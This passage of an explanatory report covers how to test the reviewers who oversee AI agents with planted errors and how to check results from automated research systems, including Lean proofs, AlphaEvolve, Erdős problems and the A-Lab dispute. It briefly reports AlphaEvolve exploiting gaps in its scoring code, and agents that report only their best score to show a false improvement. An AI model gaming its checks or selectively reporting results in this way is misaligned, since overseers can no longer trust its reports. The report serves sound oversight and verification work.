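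Comparing catch rates requires even more cases. In the invented example, the catch rate fell from 67% in the first hour to 55% after three hours. With 60 errors in each period, the true change could be anything from a 29-point fall to a 6-point rise. The company would need about 270 errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point fall. It should therefore choose one or two comparisons in advance, because if it splits the results by reviewer, weekday and type of error, some group will look bad by chance.

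Repeated tests of the same people also carry less information than the same number of tests on different people. If each reviewer sees m planted errors, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. With 12 errors per reviewer and ρ = 0.1, the 120 planted errors are worth about 57. The margin of error on the 61% catch rate grows from 9 percentage points to 13. Anthropic avoided this problem by testing each person once.

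### How these tests can mislead

The easiest errors to plant are often too obvious. A team that tested people checking emissions tables only with confused digits would have reported a catch rate of 82% and never learned that the checkers missed most rule violations. This is especially risky with AI systems that search or learn, because the errors that survive are those the evaluator didn't notice, and a person inventing test errors may not think of similar ones.

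Reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. But people can also be less careful if they know that nothing real is at stake, as may have happened with Anthropic's testers. Planting errors in ordinary work reduces both problems. Reviewers also talk to each other, so a memorable planted error may work only once. Using many different errors helps, as does checking whether the catch rate jumps soon after the first person notices one.

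Planting too many errors changes what the test measures. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful and the company plants a harmful one in every 20, it learns how reviewers perform when errors are common. At one in 1,000, as in the invented example, planted errors are still ten times as frequent as real ones, but a lower rate would take years to produce enough cases. The extra errors may help by keeping reviewers more alert, but the company can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same after the planting stops.

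The answer key can also be wrong. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on an online game in which people judged an agent's commands over 40,000 plays. Some players disputed whether reading a certain settings file was a threat, because the file exposes passwords only if the user keeps them there, and players couldn't tell from the game whether the user did. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes, the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If many good reviewers approve a planted error, testers should recheck that it is an error before blaming the reviewers.

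The score is a poor basis for rewarding or punishing reviewers. A bonus for catches alone would encourage false alarms, because reviewers can raise their catch rate by refusing more requests. Judging individuals on 12 planted errors each would also mostly reward luck. If one person catches eight and another six, there is no good reason to think the first is better.

Test results go out of date when the agent changes. A new version may stop making the slips that reviewers catch easily, so that most of its remaining mistakes look plausible. In the invented example, an agent that stopped making slips would make fewer errors overall, but its reviewers' real catch rate would fall from 45% to 38%. The company should collect new errors from each major version and repeat the test.

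## Accepting or rejecting what an automated research system reports

Planted errors work because someone knows the right answer in advance, but nobody knows it when an AI system reports a new theorem or material. Whoever decides whether to accept the result has to rely on other checks and needs to know which questions those checks don't answer.

### What each check leaves to a person

The table lists five kinds of check from strongest to weakest, simplifying the ranking by Ding and colleagues:

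| Check | What it can settle | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Whether a proof follows from the stated definitions and axioms | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether the result is new |
| Executable test | Whether a program or object passes the test as written | Whether the test measures the real aim, and whether the result holds outside the test cases |
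| Physical measurement | What an instrument recorded | What the reading means, and whether something else could explain it |
| Expert judgment | Whether someone who knows the field finds the result convincing | Whether the experts had enough time and evidence, and whether others would agree |
| Another model's opinion | Very little, though it can point to possible errors | Nearly everything |

Most results need more than one kind of check, because the most reliable checks are narrow. A proof checker is almost never wrong about whether a proof is valid, but it doesn't check whether the theorem has already been published. An expert might know that, but is much more likely to miss a faulty step in a long proof.

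FunSearch, a 2023 forerunner of AlphaEvolve from Google DeepMind, shows how much an executable test can settle. It evolved programs much as AlphaEvolve does, and its evaluator discarded any whose output broke the rules. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three points lie on a line (including lines that wrap around the edges). FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

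Any two points in this grid have exactly one third point that would complete a line. To check the answer, a computer only has to confirm that the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs is missing from the set. This check takes a moment and doesn't require anyone to trust the language model or know how it arrived at the program.

People still had to choose the problem, write the test and know that the record was 496. On a related problem, the mathematicians also read one of FunSearch's programs, noticed a symmetry in it and used that to narrow the search, which led to a better result.

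The strength of the evidence for an AlphaEvolve result depends on the task. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the benchmark since 1969. Anyone can confirm that the method works by expanding the algebra. But if AlphaEvolve makes a program run 20% faster in a test, that is evidence only about the machines and inputs in the test. Since AlphaEvolve has exploited gaps in its scoring code before, it is sensible to check the winning candidate with code that the search never used. This check can be slow and exact because it only has to run once.

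### What research systems disclose

Outsiders can repeat a check only if the developers publish enough material. Ding and colleagues read the full papers on 24 systems that automate at least one stage of research, most of them in AI and machine learning, and recorded what each one disclosed:

| Disclosure | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one point where a person is involved | 21 | 88% |
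| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How the developers selected the results they reported | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

A seed fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is a log of what the program did. Without either one, someone who runs the published code and gets a worse result can't tell whether the original result was luck.

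Nine of the systems use their results to choose the next step. In seven of them, an internal score or an automated reviewer drives this loop, and for an eighth the published material doesn't show that the loop exists. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020, has an outside check inside its loop, because it uses physical measurements to select the next experiment. CAMEO predates language-model agents, so no language-model system in the survey has such a check. ChatBattery came closest, since its developers made its final candidate in a laboratory, but they did not use laboratory results to guide each round.

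That is a demanding standard, and someone deciding whether to accept a single result often needs only a check at the end. An outside check inside the loop matters more when hundreds of steps build on one another, because the final test may show that something went wrong but not where.

One person classified the systems, and a second person classified ten of them from their abstracts alone. The two people agreed on 90% of judgments about released material, but only 60% on novelty checks and on how results were selected, and 50% on the level of autonomy. The figure for code is therefore fairly reliable, but the classification of loops is much less so. Ding and colleagues didn't run any of the published code, so the share of systems with working code may be lower than 83%.

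The 88% figure for human involvement includes many systems in which the person only supplies a topic, a template or a baseline paper, so it is not the share of systems in which someone checks the result. If the same person later signs off the finished paper, an unchecked result can look verified, because readers will assume that the signer checked whatever the system couldn't.

### When the proof is right but the statement is wrong

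Formal mathematics has the strongest check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, nobody needs to read a proof that passes, though somebody still needs to read the theorem's statement.

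Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore reject every attempt to prove it.

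A proof checker helps to catch statements that claim too much, but an error that makes a statement claim too little is more dangerous because the checker can't catch it. For example, if someone accidentally restricted the theorem to exponents that are both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a proof immediately, because no such exponents exist and there would be nothing to prove.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced one of the most important AI proofs so far, a computer-checked proof that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first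 "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

The proof was already valid, and the committee added evidence that it proved what OpenAI had announced. Douglas and colleagues compared the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and compared the Lean version with the written argument. They also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, a problem no proof checker could have detected.

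The committee kept the material private while it worked, and many mathematicians objected. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that in early November the committee planned to publish the Lean proof first and the 1,147 pages later. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, so that a proof comes out with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they concede that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. On 25 November they released everything they still held, marking each item as unassessed and listing known problems. That seems better than secrecy or a bare release, since outsiders can start looking for errors and nobody has reason to think the committee has endorsed the material.

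Many published proofs haven't had this kind of review. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

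Reading a statement can also take a lot of work. The statement of Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions within 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Reading those definitions at a minute per line would take about 93 hours. In mid-November, the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups.

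According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against omissions. If a definition accidentally left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept a proof. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

Software can do part of this work. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* describes using a program called Comparator to confirm that a proof matches a reference statement and uses only permitted axioms, though a person still has to get the reference statement right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes another method, in which one model translates the Lean statement back into literal English and a second model lists any differences from the original.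 This helps find mistakes, but either model can be wrong, so a clean result doesn't prove that the Lean statement matches the original.

### From 700 problems to five new answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists each one as open or solved. Google DeepMind tested an AI research agent on 700 of the open ones. An AI check removed most of the unpromising answers, and human experts graded those that remained:

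| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems the agent worked on | 700 |
| Answers that experts graded | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Seemingly new solutions | 5 |

The AI check saved the experts a great deal of reading, but 137 of the 200 answers it let through were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only under an interpretation that missed the problem's point, often one that made the problem trivial. The remaining 13 answered the intended question, but a report that counted "correct solutions" could have given the number as 63.

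*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five of the remaining 13 as seemingly novel, while the other eight had solutions in the existing literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the agent with four solutions, so even the final figure depends on what counts as new and as the agent's own work.

The website labels a problem "open" when its editors don't know of a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model found published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as solved. Another problem, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Finding an old solution isn't the same as solving a problem, but it is useful because it stops people from spending months on a problem that has already been solved.

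A new and correct result can still matter less than its title suggests. Problem 728 was open, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes it as a minor problem that was solved with known methods. In 2026, an AI-found counterexample disproved the famous Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. Only someone who knows the field can judge how much a result matters, and it is worth asking for that judgment separately from the judgment of correctness.

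### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and identifies what it has made. In 2023 its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they presented as new materials.

The identification relied on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, and the pattern depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared each pattern with the one expected from the predicted compound, and counted a success if enough of the sample seemed to match.

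A group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In a 2024 critique, they argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and often ignored disorder. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar elements often share positions at random. The disordered version is often a known compound, and its X-ray diffraction pattern can look very similar to that of the predicted ordered version.

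Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robot did make and measure samples without people, which supports his defence as far as the robotics is concerned, but the claim to have made new materials depended on identifying those samples correctly. Ding and colleagues take the dispute as evidence that "success" in such a laboratory depends on trustworthy identification of the product.

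The disagreement was about what the X-ray readings meant rather than the readings themselves. More readings from the same instrument, analysed by the same software, would not have settled it. A crystallographer who knew about disorder could have compared each pattern with known compounds before publication.

People can check a random sample instead of every identification. If half of the identifications were wrong, a random sample of five would contain at least one error about 97% of the time. If each pattern took two hours to check (an invented figure), five would take ten hours, little more than a working day, compared with 17 days for the run itself. Finding no errors in the five wouldn't prove much, but finding one would be a reason to check the rest before announcing anything.

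### Judging research before anyone has done it

A research proposal has no proof to check and no result to measure, so people usually rely on expert judgment. This reliance matters more as AI produces ideas faster than scientists can test them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models could take over some of the judging, using a benchmark built from experts' opinions of AI safety proposals.

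Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers read each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs of proposals.

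The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although those two were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about ten points, so the ranking of models is unreliable. The human figure is also an estimate, because often no other researcher had read both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. Where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

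Some of the models' failures had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same prompt. Anyone who uses a model to rank proposals should at least run each comparison in both orders and discard the verdict if it changes.

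The results for people are not very reassuring either. Before discussion and filtering, two experts agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Suppose that each pair has one better proposal, and that each expert picks it with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.53

which gives a = 0.62. On this reading, a lone expert would have been right about 62% of the time, hardly better than Fable 5 did on the easier pairs that survived the filter. Perhaps there is often no single right answer. In either case, one expert's approval of a proposal is weak evidence. Limiting the data to confident judgments made after a discussion raised agreement to 68%, which suggests asking two people to score a proposal separately, then having them talk.

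Agreement among experts also doesn't show that a proposal will work. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When people carried out ideas from both sources in a follow-up, the AI ideas' high novelty ratings did not hold up. *IdeaTaste* (2026) similarly found that, in blinded expert reviews, AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer short of time will probably notice the presentation first.

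Models are improving quickly at research decisions that an experiment can correct. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score by designing experiments and learning from the results. The leading models' efficiency, relative to the best human attempt on each of eight tasks, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, it may be reasonable to let an AI choose the next experiment when experiments are cheap and the score is sound, while people decide which problem is worth the budget.

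### An acceptance procedure

Before the run, the team writes down the metric, the baseline to beat, the smallest improvement that would matter and the data for the final test. If the team chooses the metric after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that makes the new system look better.

When a result arrives, the next thing to ask is how many attempts the system made. Suppose that an agent tries 100 versions of a model, none of them better than the original, and tests each on 1,000 questions. All the versions would get 80% right in the long run. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

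√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.26 percentage points

The best of ten such scores would be about 82% on average, the best of 100 about 83%, and the best of 1,000 about 84%. An agent that reports only its best score can show a three-point improvement without having improved anything. The effect is smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For a third of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey, the developers didn't disclose how they selected the results, so a reviewer often has to ask.

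A rerun on new questions removes this advantage, since the winner's lucky guesses won't carry over. Someone other than the system's operator should do the rerun, with several different seeds, and report all of the scores. The rerun also needs enough questions. If the original model and the new one answer separate sets, each set needs about 2,600 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement in accuracy from 80% to 83%.

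Rerunning a formal proof means compiling its code on another machine. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Xena's author declined to comment on it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel is also worthwhile, because Lean's kernel was found in 2026 to have a bug that could have let a false proof through.

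Someone then has to compare the claim with what the system showed. For a proof, this means reading the formal statement and every definition it depends on. In other fields, it means checking whether the test supports the claim in the paper's abstract. For example, "matches the predicted diffraction pattern" is a weaker claim than "is a new material". A specialist should search separately for earlier solutions, since a result can pass every other check and already be known.

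The last step is to record who checked what. A good model is the set of verification files that Andrew Sutherland of MIT published for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. As cited in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), they record that six kernels accept the proof and that it uses only three named axioms. A record for a smaller result might look like this (the example is invented):

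| Question | Who or what checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and an independent kernel | Both accepted it, with only the standard axioms |
| Is the statement the intended one? | A mathematician who spent three hours on 140 lines of definitions | Yes, after correcting one that excluded the hardest case; the system then proved the corrected version |
| Is it new? | Two specialists who searched for a day | They found no earlier proof, but a 1994 paper has the main idea, and the authors now cite it |
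| How many problems did the system try? | The team lead, from the full log | 340, of which it reported three |
| Does the result matter? | Nobody yet | Unknown |

Based on this record, the team can accept the theorem as true and probably new. The team doesn't yet have grounds to call it important, so the press release should wait until someone has filled in the last row.
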